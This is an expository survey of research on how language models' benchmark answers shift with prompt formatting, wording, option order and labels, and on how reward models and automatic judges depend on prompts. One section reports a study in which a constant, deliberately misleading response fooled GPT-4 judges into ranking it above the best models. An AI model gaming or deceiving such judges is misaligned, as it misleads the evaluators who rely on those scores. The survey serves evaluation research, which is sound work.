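The safest edits follow fixed rules. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) defines a grammar for prompt layouts. The grammar can change the capitalization of field names such as "Passage:" and "Answer:", the separator after each name, the characters between fields, and the style of list labels, such as (A), [A] or Roman numerals. Two layouts count as equivalent only if they have the same structure and the same field names. The instructions change with the list labels, so the model is never told to answer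 with a letter when the options are numbered.

Rewording needs more checking because a new phrase can change the meaning. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) sorts rewordings by the kind of linguistic change, such as vocabulary or syntax, to find out which kinds affect five chat models on 120 tasks. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) took templates that people had written for each dataset and removed those that changed the task or left out necessary information. In one discarded template, the model had to identify the type of information requested in "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" The expected answer was "other location", but the template did not list the categories. Models would have failed on that template, and the failures would have looked like sensitivity to wording.

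Automatic checks are weaker because they can miss changes in meaning. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, used software to replace medical terms with synonyms and to score the similarity of the old and new text by comparing their numerical representations. One of the paper's examples replaces "auscultation" (listening to sounds inside the body) with "stethoscope", the instrument used for it. Alkaeed acknowledges that these similarity scores can miss a negation or the stage of a disease. A test that relies on them may therefore count a correct response to a new meaning as an error.

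### Spread, changed answers and rankings

Researchers mostly use three measures. One is *spread*, the model's accuracy with its best format minus its accuracy with its worst. Testing more formats can increase the spread but never reduce it, so a spread from 10 formats is not directly comparable to one from 300.

The *rate of changed answers* is the share of questions that the model answers differently when given a variant instead of the original prompt. It can be high even when the spread is zero. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right with each of two wordings. It may miss the same 30 questions both times, or miss 30 with one wording and an entirely different 30 with the other. The spread is 0 in both cases, but in the second, whether the model was right depended on the wording for 60 questions.

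The third measure is how much the *ranking of models* changes from one format to another. Researchers usually compute Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)},$$

where $K$ is the number of models and $d_k$ is the difference between model $k$'s ranks in the two formats. With four models, an identical ranking gives 1, swapping two neighbours gives 0.8, and a complete reversal gives −1.

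Sadrieh links the first two measures. The *global span* of a dataset is the spread, computed from average scores. The *local span* takes the gap between the best and worst wording for each question separately, then averages those gaps. The *interaction fraction* is

$$1-\frac{\text{global span}}{\text{local span}}.$$

A spread computed from average scores can miss variation that an individual user could meet. The share missed is 0% if the same wordings are best and worst for every question, and 100% if the differences cancel out completely, as in the example with 60 questions. Across 11 datasets and four small open models, the average was 54%. The share exceeded 70% on some datasets but was only 15% on HellaSwag, where a few templates did badly on nearly every question.

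### FormatSpread

Sclar and colleagues called their method FormatSpread. Testing every format on every question would take a lot of computation, so the algorithm uses half of a fixed testing budget to look for the best format and half to look for the worst. For each format, it keeps a probability distribution over the format's true accuracy, based on the results so far. In each round of the search for the best, it draws one value from each distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a new batch of questions, and updates that format's distribution. The search for the worst tests the format with the lowest draw instead. Most of the budget therefore goes to formats that may be the best or the worst.

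The experiment covered 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. Each prompt contained an instruction and one or more solved examples, which stayed the same while the layout changed. With 10 random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points across the Llama 2 and Falcon models. The largest spread, for Llama 2 13B, was 76 points. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions) did not remove the sensitivity to layout. GPT-3.5, tested with 320 formats, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

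Changing the format could also reverse which model scored higher. When either Llama 2 13B or Llama 2 70B won by at least 2 points in one format, the other model won by at least 2 points in another format 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both differences were statistically significant, so researchers using different formats could have confidently published opposite conclusions. No format was best for every model, and Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting a range of scores across several formats.

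### One character between examples

Benchmark prompts often show the model a few solved examples before the real question. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made a smaller change, varying only the character that separated one example from the next. They tried 30 characters, including a new line, a comma and a hash sign.

| Model | Lowest MMLU score | Highest MMLU score | Spread on MMLU | Spread on ARC |
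|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7% | 52.0% | 18.3 points | 5.8 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.8% | 60.2% | 29.4 points | 10.5 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.5% | 65.0% | 23.5 points | 1.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.2% | 80.2% | 16.1 points | 2.6 points |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 78.6% | 45.6 points | not given |

Su and colleagues could put any of the models they compared in first place on MMLU by changing only the character that separates the example questions in the prompt. The best separators were often a new line or an exclamation mark.

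The spreads exaggerate the typical effect, because each depends on only two of the 30 characters. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. Its lowest score, with a question mark as the separator, was more than four standard deviations below that average and accounts for over half of the variance across all 30 characters. The effect also varied by benchmark. On ARC, three of the four open models had spreads below 6 points, but on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Llama 3.1 70B had a spread of 40 points.

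Telling the model which character separated the examples often helped. On CommonsenseQA, adding this one line to the prompt raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 29.9% to 57.8%, and of the 70B model from 52.2% to 77.8%. On ARC, the gains were 1.5 to 5 points. Part of the problem was therefore that the models could not tell what the character was for. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on conversations with randomly varied separators did not help, possibly because that training data contained no solved examples.

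### Reworded clinical questions

The stakes are higher in medicine, but the evidence from Alkaeed is limited. The study tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three models adapted to medicine on 100 questions from MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions. Valid responses fell from 98–99% with the original questions to about 96% after word substitutions and 93–95% after changes to the sentence structure.

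Alkaeed concludes that small changes in phrasing can produce harmful output. In one example, a patient's symptoms fit chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, but the model diagnosed pulmonary edema, or fluid in the lungs, after a change in sentence structure. The results table does not report how often a diagnosis changed. The paper defines its main rate as the share of valid responses, then treats it as accuracy in the conclusion. A drop of five points is only about five questions in a hundred. Even if all five changed in the same direction, a standard paired test would give a p-value of 0.06. The results suggest a small effect in old models, and some of it may come from substitutions that changed the meaning.

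### Training a model to ignore phrasing

One remedy for sensitivity to wording is to train a model on several wordings of each question. Sadrieh did this with two Llama and two Qwen models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, training them on 48 datasets and testing them on 11 others.

A parameter's *gradient* determines the direction and size of the adjustment that training makes to reduce the error on a batch of examples. Sadrieh computed a separate gradient for each wording of the same questions. For 57% of the parameters in the smaller Llama model, at least two wordings produced gradients in opposite directions, and ordinary averaging cancelled about a fifth of the gradients' size.

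One of the thesis's two new methods, Prompt-TIES, combines the gradients differently. It sets the smallest 20% of each wording's gradient values to zero. For each parameter, it then finds whether the positive or negative values have the larger total size, and averages only the values with that sign. The other method, Prompt-DARE, drops values at random instead of by size.

Both methods roughly halved the variation between wordings of the same question in the two smallest models. They lowered accuracy somewhat for Llama 3.2 1B but not for Qwen3 0.6B. The advantage disappeared in the two 8B models, where Sadrieh trained only a small set of added parameters to save computation. Mixing all the wordings at random gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models but did not reliably reduce the variation. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026)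 extends the idea from wording to question type by training on multiple-choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended versions of each question.

Consistent answers were not always correct. Sadrieh examined six questions on which ordinary training had left the smaller Llama model very inconsistent. After training with Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer to every wording of four of them, but one of those answers was wrong.

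### How much of the sensitivity comes from the scoring?

Large spreads are surprising in models trained on a wide variety of instructions. *Flaw or Artifact?* attributes much of the spread to rigid scoring. The paper tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. It scored the answers with the usual automatic methods, then again with a language model that judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

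The usual way to score multiple-choice questions was to compare the probabilities that the model assigned to the options. Scored this way, Gemma 2 got between 25% and 90% on ARC, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The judge also made model rankings more consistent. The average rank correlation between templates for four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92, which means that neighbouring models swapped places at most occasionally. On the harder GPQA questions, it rose less, from 0.15 to 0.50.

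On mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's. Stability therefore depends on whether the scoring accepts correct answers in different forms, which does not always require a judge.

Another explanation is that many test prompts do not clearly say what the model should do. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) compared ten minimal prompts with ten that stated the task and the possible labels. They tested five open models, each with and without instruction tuning. On multiple-choice tasks, the spread averaged 20–30% with minimal prompts and 2–3% with clear instructions.

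These experiments also show how a vague prompt and rigid scoring can together produce an unreliable result. If a prompt contains a film review and no instruction, the model may continue the review. The words "positive" and "negative" then both have tiny probabilities as the next word, say 0.0003 and 0.0002. The scoring program still records the more probable word as the model's judgement, although a trivial edit to the prompt could reverse their order.

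One weakness of the comparison is that the two sets of prompts came from different sources, and the researchers used GPT-4o to write more instruction prompts where they could not find ten. If the instruction prompts resembled one another more than the minimal ones did, this would also reduce the spread. Clear instructions did not always help, and on a news classification task they lowered the accuracy of all the models. Adding two solved examples per label gave the most consistent improvement.

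*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) supports the same view with 132,000 prompt variants. Results varied less when prompts used precise technical terms and stated the required action, and rewriting prompts this way reduced the variance by up to 40.7% on coding tasks. The paper also reports that prompts with high scores are more stable in general. This is partly arithmetic, since the variance of a right-or-wrong result with accuracy $p$ is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at 50% accuracy and 0.0475 at 95%.

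The same model can score very differently in different studies, which suggests that the testing method matters. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 44% on ARC in Su and colleagues' experiment with separators and 83% in *Flaw or Artifact?*. Su and colleagues say they did not design their procedure to get the best scores. The studies differed in both prompts and scoring, so the gap can't be attributed to either one alone. Still, large spreads from a procedure that hides so much of a model's ability are weak evidence about how it would behave in ordinary use.

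Some sensitivity remains even with fair scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, people also marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. For 27% of the questions, the answer was correct with some of the 12 templates and wrong with others. On GPQA, the figure was 48%. On ARC, it was still 14% for Gemma 2, the model whose overall accuracy hardly varied. The models always took the most likely token, so random sampling does not explain the changes. These figures leave out cases in which one wrong answer replaced another.

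The two sides are therefore partly measuring different things. Better scoring and clearer prompts remove most of the variation in benchmark averages and many changes in rankings. Answers to individual questions still vary a good deal, though much of that variation cancels out in an average. This is somewhat reassuring for someone using benchmarks to choose between models, but someone who asks a question once may still get an answer that depends on the prompt's wording or layout.

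The scoring method can also hide sensitivity. When Sadrieh compared the probabilities of the possible answers instead of scoring the text the models wrote, the gap between the best and worst wordings shrank. This is the opposite of what happened with Gemma 2. It may be because Sadrieh had just trained the models to answer in the expected form, so their probabilities were a better guide to what they would write. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) looks for a mathematical explanation of why wording affects a model at all.

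### Survey answers that follow the letters

If the order or labels of the options determine a model's reply to an opinion or personality question, the reply can look like an opinion. A tester cannot detect this by checking accuracy, because these questions have no correct answer.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They labelled the answer options A, B and so on, and recorded the probability each model assigned to each letter. To measure how evenly a model spread its probability, they used *normalised entropy*, which is 0 if one option gets all the probability and 1 if every option gets an equal share.

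How evenly Americans' answers are spread varies greatly from question to question. They divide almost evenly between male and female when asked their sex, but most answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. The models' answers had similar entropy on both questions. Entropy differed far more between models than between questions, which suggested that something other than the question was determining the answers.

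The researchers then put the options in every possible order while keeping the letters in alphabetical order, or used a large sample of orders when there were too many. They defined *A-bias* for a question with $k$ options as

$$P(\text{the model chooses "A"})-\frac{1}{k},$$

averaged over the orders. A model that followed only the content would choose "A" equally often as any other letter, because each option appears there equally often, so its A-bias would be 0. All the models had substantial A-bias. It was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer, some of which chose the same letter almost every time.

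When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged the answers over all the orders, the results from models without instruction tuning became nearly uniform. For example, if a model gives "A" a probability of 90% whatever it stands for, it appears to be 90% male in one order and 90% female in the other, which averages to 50% each. Averaging removes the bias but does not recover an opinion, because the model's answer depended only on the letter. A model that was undecided in both orders would have the same average, so a tester should also report the results for each order.

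The bias can also lead to false conclusions about whom a model represents. Earlier research had compared models' answers with those of demographic groups to see whose views the models matched. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models appeared closest to whichever groups gave the most evenly divided answers. Instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question, so the question did affect their answers. But on average, their answers were still no closer to the census results than to a uniform distribution, although models with more than 70 billion parameters showed signs of improvement.

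Order effects have continued to appear in small models. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that reversing the response scale moved the average answers of models based on Phi-3-mini, which favoured later options, by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. A summary measure, like benchmark accuracy, can stay stable while the answers behind it change. In *Stance Drift* (2026), reversing the order visibly changed responses but barely changed the main summary measure, which went from 0.570 to 0.584.

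### Moral choices with new labels

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) re-examined a study that had reported human-like moral preferences in language models. In that study, the models read descriptions of two accidents involving a self-driving car with failed brakes, labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", and chose which was better. The cases differed in the number, age and other characteristics of the people who would die.

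The original study had not balanced the pairs. In pairs that set a larger group against a smaller one, "Case 1" favoured the larger group about 75% of the time. A model that always replied "Case 1" would therefore have appeared to value saving more lives. It would also have appeared to prefer pets to people. After Oh and Demberg balanced the pairs, one version of the open model OLMo chose "Case 2" 99% of the time, and most of its apparent preferences were close to zero.

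They then tested four models on 50,000 balanced pairs with 16 versions of the prompt. Eight versions used the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2", and eight used "(A)" and "(B)". The other changes included reversing the labels, swapping the two accidents and altering the punctuation. This table gives the share of choices that changed from the original prompt:

| Model | Smallest change from any edit that kept the "Case" labels | Change from using "(A)" and "(B)" | Same choice in all 16 versions |
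|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.5% | 53.2% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.2% | 38.3% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.2% | 36.4% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.9% | 19.8% | 12.6% |

Oh and Demberg sampled the replies at a temperature of 0.6 and did not report how many choices changed when the same prompt was run twice. The first column gives a rough upper limit on those changes. For Llama 3 8B, the limit is so high that the new labels may have had little additional effect, but they clearly affected the other three models' choices.

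Noise also makes 16 identical choices less likely, but it cannot explain the last column by itself. If the whole 10.9% for Llama 3.1 70B were due to chance, and equally likely on every pair, the model would give its most common reply about 94% of the time. All 16 choices would then match on about 38% of the pairs ($0.942^{16}$), but they matched on only 12.6%.

Reversing the labels but leaving the accidents in the same order changed only 10% of Mistral's choices, while swapping the accidents and leaving the labels in order changed 78%. These results fit a preference for a position better than the preference for a particular label that Oh and Demberg see in them, since a model that followed the label would have changed its choice when the labels moved.

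When one case killed a group of people and the other spared them, the models usually chose to spare them, whichever prompt they received, so an inability to follow the instructions does not fully explain the results. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B were also more consistent when the choice was between more and fewer lives, or between people and pets. Labels and positions seem to matter most when the model has no strong preference based on the content, which is the situation a moral dilemma is meant to create.

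### Agreeing with a statement and its reverse

Personality questionnaires often include opposing statements, such as "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". Someone who agrees with one should disagree with the other. Sühr and colleagues found that language models may agree with both, according to *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on these models.

Reversing a statement changes its content, so this failure is undersensitivity. The usual questionnaire scoring can hide it. On a scale from 1 to 5, a tester subtracts the rating for the reversed statement from 6 and averages the result with the rating for the original. A model that gives 5 to both statements scores (5 + 1)/2 = 3, which looks like a moderate personality. If both statements had pointed the same way, the same model would have scored 5 and looked extremely extroverted. The two raw ratings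 should add up to about 6 but here add up to 10, so reporting their sum alongside the score would reveal the problem.

*Acquiescence*, the tendency to agree with anything, also occurs in people. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) tests for it with opinion questions from the Pew Research Center. The researchers reworded each question to suggest its first option, then measured how much more often the model chose that option. They also made versions with random typing errors or scrambled letters inside words, which people can usually read without changing their answers. According to Oh and Demberg, these errors also changed the models' answers significantly, so a change after a leading question is not enough to show a human-like bias.

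Stable questionnaire results don't establish that a model has a personality. Lin notes that GPT-3.5's personality scores varied less across thousands of prompt variations than scores do between people. The scores may be stable because the text is familiar, since well-known questionnaires probably appear in the training data, and they can become less consistent when the wording is less familiar.

### Evidence of more consistent values

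Other studies have found more stable answers. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024) describes a study by Jared Moore and colleagues, who asked several models 8,000 questions on 300 topics. They reworded the questions, asked related ones on the same topic, and translated them into Chinese, German and Japanese. Large models such as GPT-4 and Claude answered fairly consistently, sometimes more so than human participants. Smaller and older models were less consistent.

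The models' answers varied little on Thanksgiving or women's rights, and much more on abortion and euthanasia. This fits the results on moral choices, where form had the most influence when the content gave no clear answer. It is therefore risky to generalise from dilemmas to values as a whole, or from small models to large ones. Moore does not regard all variation as a fault, since a model may reasonably present a range of views on a disputed subject.

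More recently, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) also found little effect. Its prompts ask a model to choose between protecting a living being and protecting an object. In one, steady rain is falling on an unframed watercolour and a healthy dog in a waterproof coat, and the model must decide which to move under an awning first. The researchers paraphrased 262 such prompts and ran each version four times on four models. They found no statistically reliable shift in how often the models put the living being first. Opposite changes on different prompts could cancel out in that rate, so the result is better evidence of a stable overall tendency than of stable individual choices.

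### How a static model would score

A program that always printed "walk" would have a spread of zero, and more careful measures also fail to detect fixed answers. Sadrieh points out that a question looks stable if the model gets it wrong with every wording, and so also reports the variation on only the questions that the model gets right with at least one wording. But on a yes/no test, a program that always printed "yes" would still have zero variation, because it would get every question whose answer is "yes" right with all wordings, and the other questions would be excluded.

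Reordering the options is a partial exception. It reveals a model that always prints "A", because the letter then stands for a different answer. A model that ignores the question and always chooses the longest option still goes undetected, because reordering doesn't change which option is longest.

Suppose a prompt asks whether to protect a dog in a coat or an uncovered watercolour from the rain. A model that always picks the animal would give the same answer to every paraphrase, so rewording the prompt would not show whether the answer depends on what the rain would do. A tester would have to change the facts, by taking away the dog's coat or putting the painting behind glass.

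## Free-text answers and the automatic judges that score them

Requests for advice, explanations or reviews usually have no single correct answer, so a tester can't just check whether the model picked a different option after a content change. Comparing the wording is also unreliable. For example, replies about how to prepare for a job interview and how to prepare for a driving test might both recommend practising, sleeping well and arriving early, in completely different sentences. A program that compared the words would count them as different answers, although either reply would do for the other question. It would also treat "take the tablets with food" and "take the tablets without food" as nearly the same.

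### Mutual information between prompt and output

Mutual information gives a precise meaning to the idea that answers depend on prompts. If $X$ is the prompt and $Z$ is the answer,

$$I(X;Z)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid X).$$

The entropy $H(Z)$ measures the variety of all the answers taken together, and $H(Z\mid X)$ measures the average variety among repeated answers to the same prompt. For $n$ equally likely answers, entropy is $\log_2 n$ bits. Here are four ways a model might answer four equally common prompts, counting replies with the same meaning as one answer:

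| How the model answers | $H(Z)$ | $H(Z\mid X)$ | $I(X;Z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer to everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One of four answers at random, whatever the prompt | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A different fixed answer to each prompt | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| One of two answers at random, with a different two for each prompt | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The random answers in the second row are easy to mistake for responsive ones. They vary when a question is repeated, and the whole collection is as varied as the one in the third row. Only comparing each answer with its prompt shows that the two are unrelated.

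Mutual information does not measure correctness. A model that answered each prompt with the right answer to a different prompt would still score 2 bits. So would a model that inserted the topic of the question into a stock letter, if the tester counted the letters as different answers.

Low variety can mislead too, because a model may interpret an unclear request the same way every time. Some coding tools run a request several times and treat disagreement between the resulting programs as a sign that the request was unclear. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested this assumption with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3. They ran the programs on the same inputs and grouped those that behaved identically. In one task, the programs had to find the maximum value in a list of mixed types. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs consistently returned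 the largest number, but the benchmark's author had wanted the largest integer.

The models settled on a single wrong interpretation in about 11% of tasks on the MBPP benchmark, and in more than half when the researchers made the descriptions less clear. An interpretation counted as wrong if its programs failed the benchmark's tests, though some of these interpretations were reasonable. Because the programs agreed with each other, the user had no hint that another interpretation existed. More samples would not necessarily have helped, because if 29 programs in a row behave identically, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of further programs would differ, but still not know whether the shared interpretation is right.

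### Template collapse

Reinforcement learning can push a model towards the second row of the table. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this *template collapse*, in which the reasoning a model writes looks varied but hardly depends on the input. They trained small open models, mainly Qwen2.5-3B, on tasks such as Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Researchers often monitor this kind of training through $H(Z\mid X)$, but this can stay high throughout a collapse.

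To detect it, Wang and colleagues collect reasoning texts for $P$ prompts and compute how probable the model finds each text after every one of the prompts. *Retrieval accuracy* is the share of texts that are most probable after the prompt that produced them. If the reasoning ignores the prompt, this is about $1/P$, or 1.56% with 64 prompts. The same probabilities give an estimate of mutual information, the average over all texts $z$ of

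$$\log p(z\mid x_{\text{own}})-\log\frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P}p(z\mid x_j).$$

Suppose a text has a probability of 0.08 after its own prompt and almost 0 after three others. The average over the four prompts is about 0.02, a quarter of 0.08, so the text contributes about $\log_2 4=2$ bits. A text that is equally probable after all four contributes 0 bits. Wang and colleagues also divide by the length of the text, so that long texts don't dominate.

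In ordinary training, retrieval accuracy fell before the success rate did, while $H(Z\mid X)$ stayed high. Across runs with different settings, the best mutual information measure had a rank correlation of 0.39 with task success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. This measure is therefore a better warning sign than entropy, but the correlation is too weak for it to replace measuring success directly.

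Wang and colleagues trace the collapse to prompts on which all of a model's attempts earn similar rewards. Training reinforces attempts that do better than the average for their prompt, so it has little to reinforce on these prompts. The training objective also contains terms that keep the model close to its original version and its output varied. These terms act the same way on every prompt, and they dominate the update when the rewards barely differ.

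The remedy is to rank the prompts in each round by the variance of their rewards and train only on the top ones, for example those that together account for 90% of the total variance. With Qwen2.5-3B and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, this raised the average peak success rate on four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%. Most of the gain came from Sokoban, which rose from 12.9% to 28.9%. But with another algorithm, GRPO, success on a navigation task fell by 3 percentage points.

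These gains are weaker evidence about templates than they appear, because a model learns more from prompts with varied rewards, and training on them might raise success even if templates were not the problem. A comparison on Sokoban supports this possibility. A different filter kept all the prompts but used only the attempts with the highest and lowest rewards. Success rose from 12.9% to 16.8% even though the mutual information measure fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

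### Recombining answers and contexts

The same idea of scoring a text in a context other than its own can test what a model responds to within a sentence. Take "The librarian, who likes pasta, is famous!" Its main point is that the librarian is famous, and a natural reply would usually address that. In *Hey, wait a minute*, Kim and Misra (2025) tested whether language models prefer such replies, using a method with four steps:

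1. Divide the sentence into two statements, "The librarian likes pasta" and "The librarian is famous".
2. Have the model generate replies to each statement separately, and keep the ten most probable for each.
3. Put the original sentence back together.
4. Compute the probability of every reply after the full sentence, and compare each reply about the main point with each reply about the aside.

With $n=10$ replies of each kind, this gives 100 comparisons per sentence. The score is the share that the main point wins:

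$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[s(r_i^{\text{main}}\mid U)>s(r_j^{\text{aside}}\mid U)\bigr],\qquad s(r\mid U)=\frac{\log p(r\mid U)}{|r|}.$$

Here $U$ is the full sentence, $|r|$ is the number of tokens in the reply, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The tester doesn't need a reference answer or a judge.

A model might also score high because the main point comes last in the sentence, or because replies about fame are more common than replies about pasta. Kim and Misra therefore repeated the test with "The librarian likes pasta and is famous", which contains the same two statements but makes both main points. Across 300 sentences and ten open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the preference for the second statement was significantly stronger when the first was an aside. Instruction tuning increased this difference, while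 model size had no notable effect.

They also made the replies begin with either "No, that's not true" or "Hey, wait a minute", which people use to respond to a side remark. "Hey, wait a minute" weakened the preference for the main point, but only in sentences that contained an aside. So the models' probabilities reflected a fairly subtle feature of the context, although the experiment covers only one sentence structure.

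To test for static answers, one could generate a reply to each prompt in a contrast pair and compute each reply's probability after both prompts. A reply that depends on its prompt should be more probable after that prompt than after the other. Shuffling answers among many questions turns this comparison into a significance test. But the test requires access to the model's token probabilities, and a reply may be much more probable after one prompt just because it repeats a word from that prompt.

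### A constant response that won benchmarks

Many benchmarks for free-text answers use an automatic judge, a language model that scores each answer or compares it with another model's. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these benchmarks with a "null model", a program that returned the same irrelevant text for every instruction. The judge was a version of GPT-4 from November 2023.

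| Benchmark | Instructions | Constant response | Best verified model at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate, adjusted for length) | 805 | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 500 | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score from 1 to 10) | 80 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Zheng and colleagues designed the text to mislead the judge. More ordinary constant responses, such as one that praised its own accuracy and completeness, won less than 1% of the comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0. The scores in the table therefore show a security flaw, not that the judge normally favoured irrelevant answers.

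AlpacaEval adjusts for length to stop long answers from gaining an unfair advantage. This adjustment raised the constant response's win rate, which was 76.9% without it.

The score of an ordinary constant response is a useful baseline for any benchmark with an automatic judge, like the majority-class rate on a test with fixed answers. AlpacaEval did well by this measure, but the constant responses that failed did not address any of the instructions. Generic advice that partly fits many of the instructions would be a harder test.

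### Reward models without the right prompt

A reward model gives a numerical score to a response, given a prompt. Developers use these scores to train language models and to choose the best of several answers. Many reward models learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, the usual loss is

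$$-\log\sigma\bigl(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\bigr),$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts the difference into a probability. If people tend to prefer longer or tidier responses, a model can reduce this loss without using $x$ at all. *RRM* (2024) describes this problem and adds training data meant to remove it, which raised one reward model's accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench from 80.61% to 84.15%.

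*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested how much four mathematics reward models used the question. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the reward model chose one. The researchers then removed the question from the reward model's input or replaced it with one from another problem. The table gives the average accuracy of the chosen solutions on four benchmarks, with 16 candidates per problem for the Skywork models and 8 for the Llama models.

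| Reward model | No reward model | Right question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Skywork 7B | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, scoring whole solutions | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, scoring steps | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the question matters little. The Skywork results are weak evidence either way, because these reward models improved accuracy by only 2 or 3 points to begin with. The first Llama model improved accuracy by 10.4 points with the question and 7.4 without it, so it kept about 71% of its benefit. When it was given the wrong question, accuracy was slightly lower than with no reward model.

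A wrong question affected the reward model's scores, so the model wasn't ignoring the question. A worked solution probably repeats so much of the problem that the reward model can often score it without the question, but a question that doesn't match the solution still changes the score. Changing the numbers in the question also shifted one Skywork model's scores considerably, more than removing the question did.

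Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, found that reward models' scores dropped sharply for mismatched prompts outside mathematics. They scored each response with its own prompt and with four random ones. Across seven reward models, responses scored highest with their own prompt 88–99% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. A wrong prompt lowered the score by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations on average.

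Some prompts might get higher scores whatever the response is, so they repeated the test with the same stock reply in place of every response. The original prompt then won only 19–21% of the time, which rules out this explanation. But a random prompt is usually about a different subject, and a model could detect the mismatch from the vocabulary alone. The test was harder with related prompts that asked for something else, and the drop was smaller for almost every model.

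How much the prompt matters also depends on how the scores are used. Choosing among answers to one prompt requires only ranking them, but developers also use reward models to select the best training examples from a pool of many prompts, which requires scores that are comparable between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with the same fixed instruction and measured the correlation between the average score for each prompt's responses and their average human rating. It fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 with the real prompts to between −0.03 and 0.15. Without the real prompts, the scores therefore indicated little about which prompts had received better answers.

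Two other methods are meant to make reward models depend more on the prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, split the reward model's score into a part that depends on the response alone and a part that also depends on the prompt, and use the first part to prioritise training examples. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) trains a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the response, and uses the results to guide the reward model's training.

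Leaving out part of the prompt can also make a judge's feedback harmful. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied what three judges saw on seven benchmarks and found that this mattered more than the choice of judge, even though the judges' prices differed at least tenfold. Revising answers with feedback from a judge that had not seen the material the answers had to respect made them worse than the originals. On instruction-following tasks, the answers got worse with each round of revision, even when the judge had seen the request but not its constraints.

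### Reviews of papers with planted flaws

A review of a research paper is a long free-text answer that should depend on whether the paper's argument holds up. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested whether automatic reviewers meet this standard, using 133 accepted papers on AI and language processing. They used a language model to make 391 versions with a flaw in the reasoning. In one, a score in a table was changed from 0.907 to 0.807, so the result no longer supported the paper's conclusion. Another claimed to beat all existing models, where the original claimed only to beat certain earlier methods.

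The control set consisted of 540 versions with harmless edits, such as switching between active and passive voice, using British spelling, adding typing errors or changing the layout.

Twelve automatic reviewers, based on models such as GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V3, reviewed the original papers and the edited versions. Dycke and Gurevych compared the reviews of the edited versions with those of the originals on three measures: the number of comments related to soundness, the share of positive statements and the overall score. The effects of the flaws did not differ significantly from those of the harmless edits on any measure for any reviewer.

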